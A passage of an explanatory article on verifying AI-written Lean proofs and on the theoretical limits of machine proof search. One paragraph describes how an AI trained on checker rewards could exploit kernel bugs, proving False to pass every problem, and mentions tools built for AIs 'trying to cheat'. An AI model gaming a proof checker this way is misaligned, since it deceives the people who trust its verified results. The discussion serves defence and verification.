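If people can't keep up with the reading, machines will have to do much of the checking too. But someone who hears only that "Lean accepted it" can still be badly misled. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who runs the blog, lists four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially an AI-written one:

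1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people care about?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

### Whether the statement is the right one

Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a careless Lean version, which amounts to this:

```lean
∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
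```

Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and setting a = b = c = 0 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Adding the conditions `0 < a`, `0 < b` and `0 < c` fixes it.

This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is worse. Typing `a < 0` instead of `0 < a`, for example, would produce a statement about natural numbers below zero. There aren't any, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

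Buzzard asked the same question about OpenAI's October release. About 290 of its theorems came with Lean code, but for about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls the corollary impressive in itself and points out that OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem. Still, a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves its main theorem.

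There are two figures for how much of the release has Lean code, and they measure different things. Leech and colleagues reported on October 10 that 42% of the 372 results had a complete Lean proof. A month later, Buzzard put the share of the 722 papers with any Lean code at around 45%, or about 325 papers. His impression is that OpenAI went ahead with the release before some formalizations were finished, so a paper can count towards the 45% even if its code proves only an intermediate lemma.

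An expert can usually check quickly whether a Lean statement matches the intended theorem, provided Mathlib already has the definitions. The check is harder when definitions are missing, as they are for the Hodge conjecture. A formal statement of the conjecture, proposed for Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems in Lean, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. If an error in those lines made the statement trivial, an AI prover could find the trivial proof, and its developers could mistakenly announce that they had settled a Millennium Prize problem.

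The classification of finite simple groups raises a similar difficulty. It lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 sporadic groups that fit no general pattern. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in October. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

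The proof is good evidence against some errors in the definitions but not others. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition had left a group off, the theorem would be false and Axiom's agents couldn't have proved it. But a definition that was too broad would make the list too long and the theorem easier to prove.

### Whether the code compiles and proves that statement

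Compiling a Lean project means running Lean on all its files and getting no errors. This is routine for a small project. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his own machine ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. Buzzard had put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because unfamiliar code can in theory delete files while it compiles.

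A Lean project can compile without proving its main theorem. If a proof contains `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, Lean gives a warning rather than an error. Lean also accepts any declared axiom without proof, so a dishonest author could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Readers can't be expected to find such a line among millions of others.

For high-risk cases, including proofs by an AI that might be trying to cheat, Lean's reference manual recommends a tool called Comparator. It works as follows:

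1. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem's statement in a short "challenge" file, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. Comparator builds the submitted code in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as plain data.
3. Outside the sandbox, Comparator confirms that the exported theorem matches the challenge and uses only permitted axioms. It then replays the proof through Lean's kernel, an outside checker or both.

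People then only have to understand the challenge file and the definitions it uses, whether the proof has ten lines or 17 million.

### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel checks that a proof is valid, but bugs in it came to light in the summer of 2026. The first to get wide attention involved the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, both accepted it because it exploited a bug in each, so it did not actually disprove the conjecture.

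*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) traces the Lean bug to nested types, such as a tree that consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites such definitions in a simpler form, and this sometimes removed a parameter before the kernel had checked it. Someone could put nonsense in that parameter and use it to prove `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from `False`, so anyone who proved it could also "prove" the Collatz conjecture or its opposite. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug.

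Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. Its developers had already fixed the bug, but a week-old copy still had it. De Moura concludes that a second kernel still helps if people keep their copies up to date, because getting an invalid proof past both kernels took two different bugs.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts this. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares the practice to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. But two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher, using a cybersecurity AI, had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These bugs show that a second kernel can catch errors that the first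 one misses. Paulson's claim about the historical record may still be right, because people went looking for these bugs and the bugs had not led anyone to believe a false theorem.

Bugs outside the kernel can also make a false proof look genuine. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in Lean's function for extracting pieces of text. Ilunga used it to make Lean show its usual blue tick marks beside a very short, false proof of the theorem. He found the bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

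An AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the checker accepts, so a proof of `False` would earn full reward on every problem, including those whose statements are false. A system that makes millions of attempts also has far more chances than a person to find a bug by accident. But Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone explicitly asked it to. Anyone could also detect an exploit later by rechecking the proof file after the developers fix the bug.

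### Checkers with their own proofs of soundness

A more lasting answer is to prove that a checker can't accept a false theorem. Claude wrote such a checker, con-leche, and the proof under Breitner's supervision. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, the proof interprets each Lean type as a set and each object of that type as a member of the set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so a proof of `False` would have to be a member of the empty set. No such member exists, so con-leche can't accept a proof of `False`.

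Breitner's first attempt was a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It could handle a good part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. Con-leche avoids this slowdown because its proof covers all its steps in advance. It checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, executing fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The proof covers con-leche's code but not the compiler that turns the code into a running program, which could still have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A compiler bug would have to affect both Lean and Rust in the same way to let a false theorem through both checkers.

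Con-leche's soundness proof still depends on the consistency of set theory, which nearly all of modern mathematics assumes, and on Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof. Relying on the kernel adds little risk, though it sounds circular, because a false theorem could get through only if con-leche contained a mistake and a bug in the kernel had also caused it to accept the faulty soundness proof. The largest remaining risk is a wrong statement or definition, which no checker can detect.

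Some mathematicians want more than verification by Lean. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. This is a reasonable standard for understanding a theorem, but mathematicians already rely on many published theorems whose proofs they have never read. With Lean, they can at least repeat the check themselves.

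### The Riemann hypothesis in one day

The Riemann proof was a severe test of all this, with 17 million lines in 175,187 files, or modules. People mostly agreed on how to check it and used Buzzard's four questions.

The statement was the easy part because experts had already vetted Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib writes the trivial zeros as −2 × (n + 1) because its natural numbers start at 0, the same detail that made the careless version of Fermat's theorem false. It also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function is infinite, because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere and Mathlib assigns an artificial one there.

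Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code, and all got the same exported proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the Mathlib files involved were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had tampered with the definitions. The main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets you pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets you treat equivalent objects, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, as the same.

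To confirm that the code proved the right statement, volunteers wrote a challenge file that depended only on Mathlib. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that Comparator and a separate comparison tool in con-leche both found an exact match. By the evening of November 20, the day of the release, several checkers had also accepted the proof:

| Checker | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | Lean's official kernel, rerun on the compiled files | accepted all 175,187 modules |
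| nanoda | independent kernel in Rust | accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | kernel closely modelled on the official one | accepted all modules, five of them only with a higher limit on computing steps |
| con-leche | kernel with a proof of its own soundness | accepted the exported proof in just over 3 minutes |

The official kernel was still checking the exported proof that evening and accepted it by the next day. The copy of con-leche that came with Lean couldn't check the proof because it didn't support one kind of definition used in it, but the newest development version supported that kind.

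Using checkers with different origins helped. The proof used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the bug that Ilunga described. Nothing suggests that the proof exploited this bug, and a Rust program such as nanoda wouldn't have had it. Claude helped find the proof, wrote con-leche and helped Sutherland run his checks. Anyone who distrusts Claude's work can still rely on nanoda and the official kernel, which are older and have human authors.

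### Formalizing whole areas of mathematics

All of this requires a formal proof, and until recently those were extremely laborious to write. Autoformalization, or formalization by AI, changed that within about a year. Hales describes a September 2025 formal proof of the prime number theorem in which people had to step in whenever the AI got stuck. By May 2026, a group at Meta had autoformalized much of 26 textbooks.

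Dozens of Claude agents wrote Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, building on Mathlib and two other human-written libraries. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other Lean code for the project, though they occasionally told the agents what to prioritise. The agents proved 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas.

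Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of statements and their dependencies. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it, and this caught several false ones.

Anthropic says the run used about six billion output tokens. That would cost about $300,000 at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which Willison calculates to be about $50 per million tokens. The real cost may be quite different, since Anthropic used its own model and the figure leaves out the failed attempts and the computers that ran Lean. For comparison, Buzzard has a £1 million grant to spend five years on a formal proof of the same theorem.

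His project is still useful because he is formalizing a more modern proof, adding the basic objects of number theory to Mathlib, and writing a guide for exploring the argument. Anthropic's code does none of this, and Anthropic says most of the code isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare the code with the published papers. The final theorem is the right one, but some intermediate results cover only the special cases the proof needs, and others use different definitions.

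*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) argues that formal code is worth little if nobody uses it. Its example is an AI-written proof about packing balls in eight dimensions. The team that had been formalizing the same result by hand tried to clean up the AI's code, then decided it was easier to discard it and start again, still with plenty of help from AI. The objection is fair for old theorems that nobody doubts, but weaker for a new AI-written proof, where people first want to know whether the theorem is true.

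Formalizing an old theorem can also turn up mistakes. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups filled about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's agents turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. During this work, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for one of the main steps, and their proof takes a different route (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*).

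Axiom has also tried to produce code that others can build on. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a 16-million-line version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, with each Lean definition and theorem linked to the original text. If the code works as intended, it could supply many of the definitions that Mathlib lacks, although people would still need to check them.

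Smaller formalization projects no longer need a laboratory's budget. Anthropic's researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem in three days using three ordinary subscriptions. The theorem is that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

### Proofs in prose

Most proofs are still written in prose, so an expert has to find the mistakes. Checking proofs this way was slow long before AI. In 1908 someone offered a prize of 100,000 marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and people submitted 621 wrong ones in the first year. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof in 1993, several mathematicians studied it intensively for two months before one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed another year to repair it, with help from Richard Taylor.

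AI has made this problem much larger. Avigad and colleagues find most of the write-ups in the October release impenetrable, and say that many differ from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* explains how such differences arise. An AI translating a prose proof into Lean succeeds if Lean accepts any proof of the theorem, so it may replace a faulty step with a different one that works. Lean then confirms the theorem even though the error remains in the paper.

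The same paper proves that no computer program can remove every ambiguity from mathematical prose in general, so no program can be guaranteed to translate every paper faithfully. This result concerns the worst case, and mathematicians already write clearly enough for experts to agree on what most statements mean.

The surge in papers extends well beyond mathematics. arXiv, the website where researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science post papers before publication, limited each submitter to two papers a month from October 2026. It called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and Times Higher Education reported that they still rose in October, to 42,152. Under the cap, one submitter would need about 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. OpenAI had put them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where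 the cap doesn't apply.

A cap on the number of papers slows down careful and careless authors alike. A formal proof would be a better filter, because the author has to do the work of producing it and a journal can check it with little effort. The referee could then concentrate on whether the result is interesting and the explanation is clear. Buzzard expects autoformalization to make refereeing far less painful. He also hopes it will show exactly which unproved results, supposedly "known to the experts", some published papers depend on.

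### Does checking limit the total?

Computing power is not yet much of a limit on checking formal proofs. Con-leche needed just over three minutes and about 50 gigabytes of memory to check the Riemann proof. But the exported proof file was about 62 gigabytes, and de Moura says people are already proposing libraries of more than a billion lines. At the same size per line, the file for a billion lines would be about 3.6 terabytes. De Moura says the current way of running outside checkers doesn't scale to libraries of that size. The Lean team is working on more compact files and on checking only the parts that have changed, which looks like ordinary engineering.

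Attention is scarcer. Dozens of people rushed to check the Riemann proof and finished in a day, but five weeks after the October release, nobody had systematically asked the same four questions about its roughly 290 theorems with Lean code. Buzzard has no reason to think the tests would fail, and nothing prevents people from running them. A company could automate most of this work by running Comparator on every result before release, but people would still have to write or approve the challenge files.

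How long an expert needs to approve a theorem's statement depends on the field. If Mathlib already has the definitions, it may take only minutes, so a few dozen experts could approve thousands of statements a year. A statement that rests on thousands of lines of new definitions could take weeks, but every later theorem in the field can then use the same definitions.

Machines can build on each other's formal results without waiting for any of this. But if an early definition is wrong, they could prove thousands of correct theorems about the wrong objects before anyone noticed.

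## Are there proofs that no machine could find?

A simple program could find every proof that exists in a formal system, given unlimited time. But some statements have no proof in a given system, and others have proofs too long for anyone to write down. Logicians discovered most of these limits in the 1930s, and people often cite them as reasons computers can't replace mathematicians. The same limits apply to people, unless human insight goes beyond all fixed rules, as the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued.

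### Statements that a system can't settle

A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and rules for deriving further statements. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, states that any consistent formal system that can handle a certain amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that claims about proofs became claims about whole numbers. He then constructed a statement G that is equivalent to "G has no proof in this system". If the system could prove G, it could also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. So a consistent system can't prove G, which means G is true. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser refined the argument to construct a statement that a consistent system can neither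 prove nor disprove.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out a single system that settles every mathematical statement. Adding the unprovable statement G as an axiom gives a new system with an unprovable statement of its own. People often conclude that some truths can't be proved at all, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* calls this a misunderstanding, because any statement has a proof in some system, if only one that includes it as an axiom.

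Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. This is why the soundness proof for the checker con-leche still has to assume that set theory is consistent.

Gödel's unprovable statements are enormous formulas of no other interest, but there are more natural examples. One concerns sequences like the following, which starts with 4, written with powers of 2 as 2². Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1 = 26. Writing 26 with powers of 3, changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41, and the next step gives 60. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that such a sequence always eventually falls to 0, whatever the starting number. Starting from 4, the number of steps this takes has about 121 million digits.

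In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, can't prove Goodstein's theorem. Goodstein's proof needs infinite numbers, which set theory supplies. Mathematicians routinely use axioms that strong, and so does Lean, so the limits of Peano arithmetic don't prevent either people or machines from proving the theorem.

The continuum hypothesis is a harder case. It is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory, called ZFC, are more than enough for ordinary mathematics. But assuming that ZFC is consistent, Gödel showed that it can't disprove the continuum hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that it can't prove it either. Everyone accepts Goodstein's theorem as true, but nobody has found axioms that settle the continuum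 hypothesis and that most mathematicians accept. A machine can derive consequences from any proposed axiom, but neither a machine nor a human mathematician can show by derivation that the axiom is the right one to adopt.

ZFC may also be unable to settle some famous open problem, in which case an AI could search forever without finding a proof or a disproof. The best it could do would be to prove that ZFC can't settle the problem, as Cohen did for the continuum hypothesis, and a machine can search for that proof like any other.

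### Deciding whether a proof exists

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no general method, and therefore no machine, can always tell whether a statement has a proof. In a passage quoted in *godels lost letter* (2009), Turing stressed that this is quite different from Gödel's result, which was that there are particular statements a system can neither prove nor disprove.

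Turing's argument starts by supposing that a program H could always predict whether another program will eventually stop. You could then write a program D that reads the code of any program, uses H to predict whether that program stops when it runs on its own code, and does the opposite. If D runs on its own code, it stops exactly when H predicts that it won't, so H can't exist. For any program, you can also write a logical formula that has a proof exactly when the program stops. A general test for provability could therefore be used to build H, so no such test can exist either.

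A machine can find every proof that exists in a formal system. It lists all strings of symbols, shortest first, and checks whether each is a proof of the statement. If there is a proof, the machine will reach it. If there isn't, the machine will run forever, and you can never be sure when to stop it. Running a second search for a disproof helps only if the system can prove or disprove the statement, which Gödel showed isn't guaranteed.

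So a machine with unlimited time could find any proof that a person could write in Lean. But trying every string would take far too long. With 50 symbols, there are 50¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁶⁹⁹, strings of 1,000 characters. A computer that had checked a billion billion strings a second since the Big Bang would have finished only those of up to 20 characters. The last line of the Lean proof about even numbers, near the start of this article, has 23 characters. Useful provers, human or machine, therefore have to try promising ideas first.

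Turing's theorem gives people no advantage over computers if a computer can carry out every step-by-step method that a person can. This assumption is called the Church–Turing thesis, and Nesterov (*Can AI truly prove anything?*, 2026) knows of no serious counterexample. Some authors have imagined a computer that falls into a black hole and completes infinitely many steps in a finite time, but Nesterov doubts that anybody believes this is physically possible.

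### The Lucas–Penrose argument

People might still have an insight that isn't a step-by-step method. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, used Gödel's theorem to argue that they do:

1. A machine that produces theorems of arithmetic follows fixed rules, so it corresponds to some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, it has a Gödel statement G that it can't prove, so the machine can't produce G as a theorem.
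3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't, so the human mind is not that machine.

Lucas meant this as a method to use against any machine that someone proposes as a model of the mind. He didn't claim that people are better at mathematics overall.

The main objection is to step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if S is consistent*, and S itself can prove this conditional statement. To go further than the machine, the person has to know that S is consistent. It seems reasonable to claim this knowledge for Peano arithmetic, but hardly for a system complicated enough to reproduce everything a mathematician might think. Experts have misjudged far simpler systems. In 1932 Church suggested to Gödel that Church's new system might escape the incompleteness theorem, but Stephen Kleene and Rosser later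 proved that system inconsistent.

Lucas gave two answers to this, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. He said that human contradictions are mistakes that people correct when they notice them, and that we may have to assume our own consistency to think at all. But assuming consistency is weaker than knowing it, and a machine can make the same assumption.

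A second objection is that the machine could adopt G as a new axiom. Lucas replied that this creates a different machine, with a new Gödel statement. He was right about any machine whose axioms never change, but an AI prover can move to stronger axioms when it has reason to trust them, as mathematicians do when they accept G.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that you can't write down the Gödel statement for your own mind unless you know exactly which system it follows. You might be a machine and be unable to find out which one. C. H. Whiteley gave a simpler parallel with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everybody except Lucas can see that it is true and say so without contradiction. So people seem to have blind spots like the one Lucas found in machines.

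According to Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, Penrose's version starts by supposing that some system F captures all of your reasoning. Since you know that your reasoning is sound, you know that F is sound, and also that F′ is sound, where F′ is F plus the assumption that you are F. You therefore know that the Gödel statement of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove it, so F doesn't capture all of your reasoning. This is cleverer than Lucas's version, but it still requires you to know that your own reasoning is sound, and many mathematicians have been confident in reasoning that turned out to be wrong.

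The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a wide consensus that Gödel's theorems don't show that the mind is not a machine. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, reaches the same conclusion and notes that Gödel himself didn't think his theorems were enough to show this. In 1951 Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. He believed the first, but for philosophical reasons.

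Even if Lucas were right, it would make little difference to the automation of mathematics. His argument would show only that a machine cannot prove statements like G, which mathematicians hardly ever want to prove.

### Proofs too long to write down

A statement can have a proof that is too long for anyone ever to find. Suppose you could calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. A computer could then check every string up to that limit and decide whether the statement was provable, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible. So no such limit can be calculated, and even the shortest proofs of some fairly short statements must be extremely long. This holds for Lean and any other system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic.

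Stronger axioms can shorten a proof enormously, as Gödel pointed out in 1936. Consider this statement:

"This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols."

A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If the statement had a proof of fewer than a googolplex symbols, it would be false, and checking the proof within Peano arithmetic would show this. Peano arithmetic would then be inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement is true. The statement even has a proof in Peano arithmetic, which goes through every shorter string and confirms that none is a proof, but that proof takes at least a googolplex symbols. If you add an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the argument in this paragraph becomes a short proof.

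The philosopher George Boolos gave a less contrived example in his 1987 paper "A Curious Inference". It has five premises, which in ordinary notation are:

f(n, 1) = 2

f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2

f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

D(1)

If D(x), then D(x + 1)

You can read D(x) as "domino x falls". Domino 1 falls, and each falling domino knocks over the next. The conclusion, D(f(5, 5)), is that domino f(5, 5) falls.

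The function f grows extremely fast. Its first two levels are f(1, x) = 2x and f(2, x) = 2ˣ. At the next level, f(3, x) is a stack of x twos, each the exponent of the one below, so f(3, 3) = 2^(2²) = 16 and f(3, 4) = 65,536. A stack of five twos equals a number with 19,729 digits. The value of f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

Domino f(5, 5) obviously falls, because all the dominoes do. But in first-order logic, the weak system in Boolos's example, statements can only be about individual dominoes, and the premises include no rule for drawing conclusions about the whole row. A proof doesn't have to go through the dominoes one at a time, but Ketland puts the length of even the shortest proof at no less than an exponential tower of 65,536 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on), far too long to write down with all the atoms in the universe.

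In second-order logic, you can also make statements about sets. You define N as the collection of things that belong to every set that contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains x + 1. You then show that every domino in N falls and that f(5, 5) is in N. The whole proof takes a page or two. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2022) presents it as fourteen lemmas, each of which the proof assistant Isabelle verified quickly. Automated provers have since found a short proof by themselves, after people supplied suitable notation.

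The right definition can therefore matter more than any amount of computing. Machines have the advantage when a proof is merely very long. No person could have written 17 million lines of Lean about the Riemann hypothesis in six weeks. Nobody knows whether the problems mathematicians care about have proofs of a manageable length, because an open problem whose shortest proof has 10¹⁰⁰ symbols would look much like any other open problem.

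### How hard it is to find a short proof

Even a short proof can be hard to find. In a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann dated March 20, 1956, Gödel asked how hard the search can be (*Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, 1956). He imagined a machine that determines whether a formula has a proof n symbols long, and let φ(n) be the number of steps the best such machine needs for the hardest formula. If φ(n) grew only as fast as kn or kn², for some constant k, he wrote, machines could entirely replace "the intellectual work of the mathematician on yes-or-no questions", apart from the choice of axioms. He reasoned that a mathematician could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

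For n = 1,000, kn² is a million times k, whereas a blind search covers 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings. Gödel thought growth as slow as kn² was entirely possible.

The letter came to light around 1989. Urquhart's *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* says its question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems where a computer can check a proposed solution that fast. Searching for a proof of at most n symbols belongs to NP, because checking a proof is quick. It is also NP-complete, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. So a fast method that always finds a short proof when there is one is possible only if P = NP.

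Most computer scientists expect that P and NP are different, though neither people nor AI have proved it. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is 96% confident. His confidence fell from 97% to 95% when AI from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving a standard NP-complete problem takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. It rose to 96% in November, when both companies released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

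Even if P equaled NP, the polynomial-time method for finding proofs might be too slow to use. A method that took n¹⁰⁰ steps to find a proof of n symbols would need 10³⁰⁰ steps for a proof of 1,000 symbols.

The philosophers of mathematics Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo think results like these give a reason to doubt that AI will make open problems easy. Their argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* has three premises. The first is that finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics and is roughly as hard as deciding, in general, whether a statement follows from given axioms. The second is that this general problem is extremely hard or undecidable for most theories of interest. The third is that such problems stay hard on any computer we could build. Dean and Naibo conclude that settling important open questions will stay hard too.

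They quote a 1974 address in which the computer scientist Michael Rabin made a similar argument. Rabin and Michael Fischer had studied Presburger arithmetic, which covers whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. It is complete and decidable, so a computer can in principle settle every statement in it. But the two men proved that any method needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some statements of n symbols, where c is a constant. If c were 0.1, some statement of 100 symbols would take about 10³⁰⁸ steps.

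The weak point is the assumption that finding the proofs people want is about as hard as the general problem. A worst-case result guarantees only that some statements are hard, and people may never ask about those. Presburger arithmetic is hard in the worst case, but it includes statements such as "the sum of two even numbers is even", and Lean's `omega` tactic proves many of these almost instantly.

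Another example is a puzzle about triples of whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Can you colour every whole number red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour? There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825. In 2016 Marijn Heule and his colleagues used a solver for an NP-complete problem to show that none of them works. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, but it ruled out nearly all the colourings in large groups rather than one by one.

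Dean and Naibo count this as brute force, and they had a fair point about the machines' successes at the time. Machines had mostly settled statements of the form "there is a number n such that …", which you can confirm by trying one number after another. Dean and Naibo knew of no important open question of the form "for all n …" that a machine had settled. That changed in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a "for all n …" statement, and most of OpenAI's October results are general proofs.

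Dean and Naibo also conceded that enough successes could make their argument obsolete in practice, though the theorems behind it would still hold. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes a similar situation outside mathematics, in which AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, while the codes that P = NP would break remain secure.

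If P and NP differ, no fast prover will find every short proof, and the missed proofs may include those of some interesting theorems. But human brains would face the same limit unless they can outperform computers on NP-complete problems, and there is no evidence that they can.

### What a transformer can compute

The last kind of limit applies only to language models. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that pass the text through a fixed number of layers to produce the next token. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text take a weighted average of information from other positions. A longer text requires more computation in each layer, but the number of layers stays the same. So in a single pass, the model can't carry out a long chain of steps in which each depends on the one before.

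*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the theorems that make this precise. Suppose the text has n tokens and the transformer stores each number with about log n digits. Then the yes-or-no questions it can answer in one pass all belong to a class called TC⁰. These are the questions that can be answered by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates in which, as n grows, the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n and the longest path stays within a fixed length. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and the circuit needs such gates to reproduce the averages in attention.

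For example, a single pass probably can't determine whether two points in a large network are connected, according to *Let Me Think!* (2025). You would normally follow the links one after another, and the route may have far more links than the model has layers. This limit isn't certain, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P.

A reasoning model gets round this by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back. How much this helps depends on how many it can write:

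| Tokens of intermediate steps | Questions the model can answer |
|---|---|
| none | at most TC⁰ |
| about log n | at most TC⁰ |
| up to a fixed power of n | exactly P |
| unlimited | anything a computer can |

The rows assume slightly different versions of attention. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved the third row by showing that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine with t written tokens. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, which moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. The transformer has no tape, so each token records what the machine wrote, which way it moved and what state it is in. To find the symbol at the current position, the transformer:

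1. adds up all the past moves to work out where the machine is now;
2. finds the last time the machine was at that position;
3. reads what it wrote there.

This doesn't need high numerical precision. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1. The number of layers has to grow, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles it.

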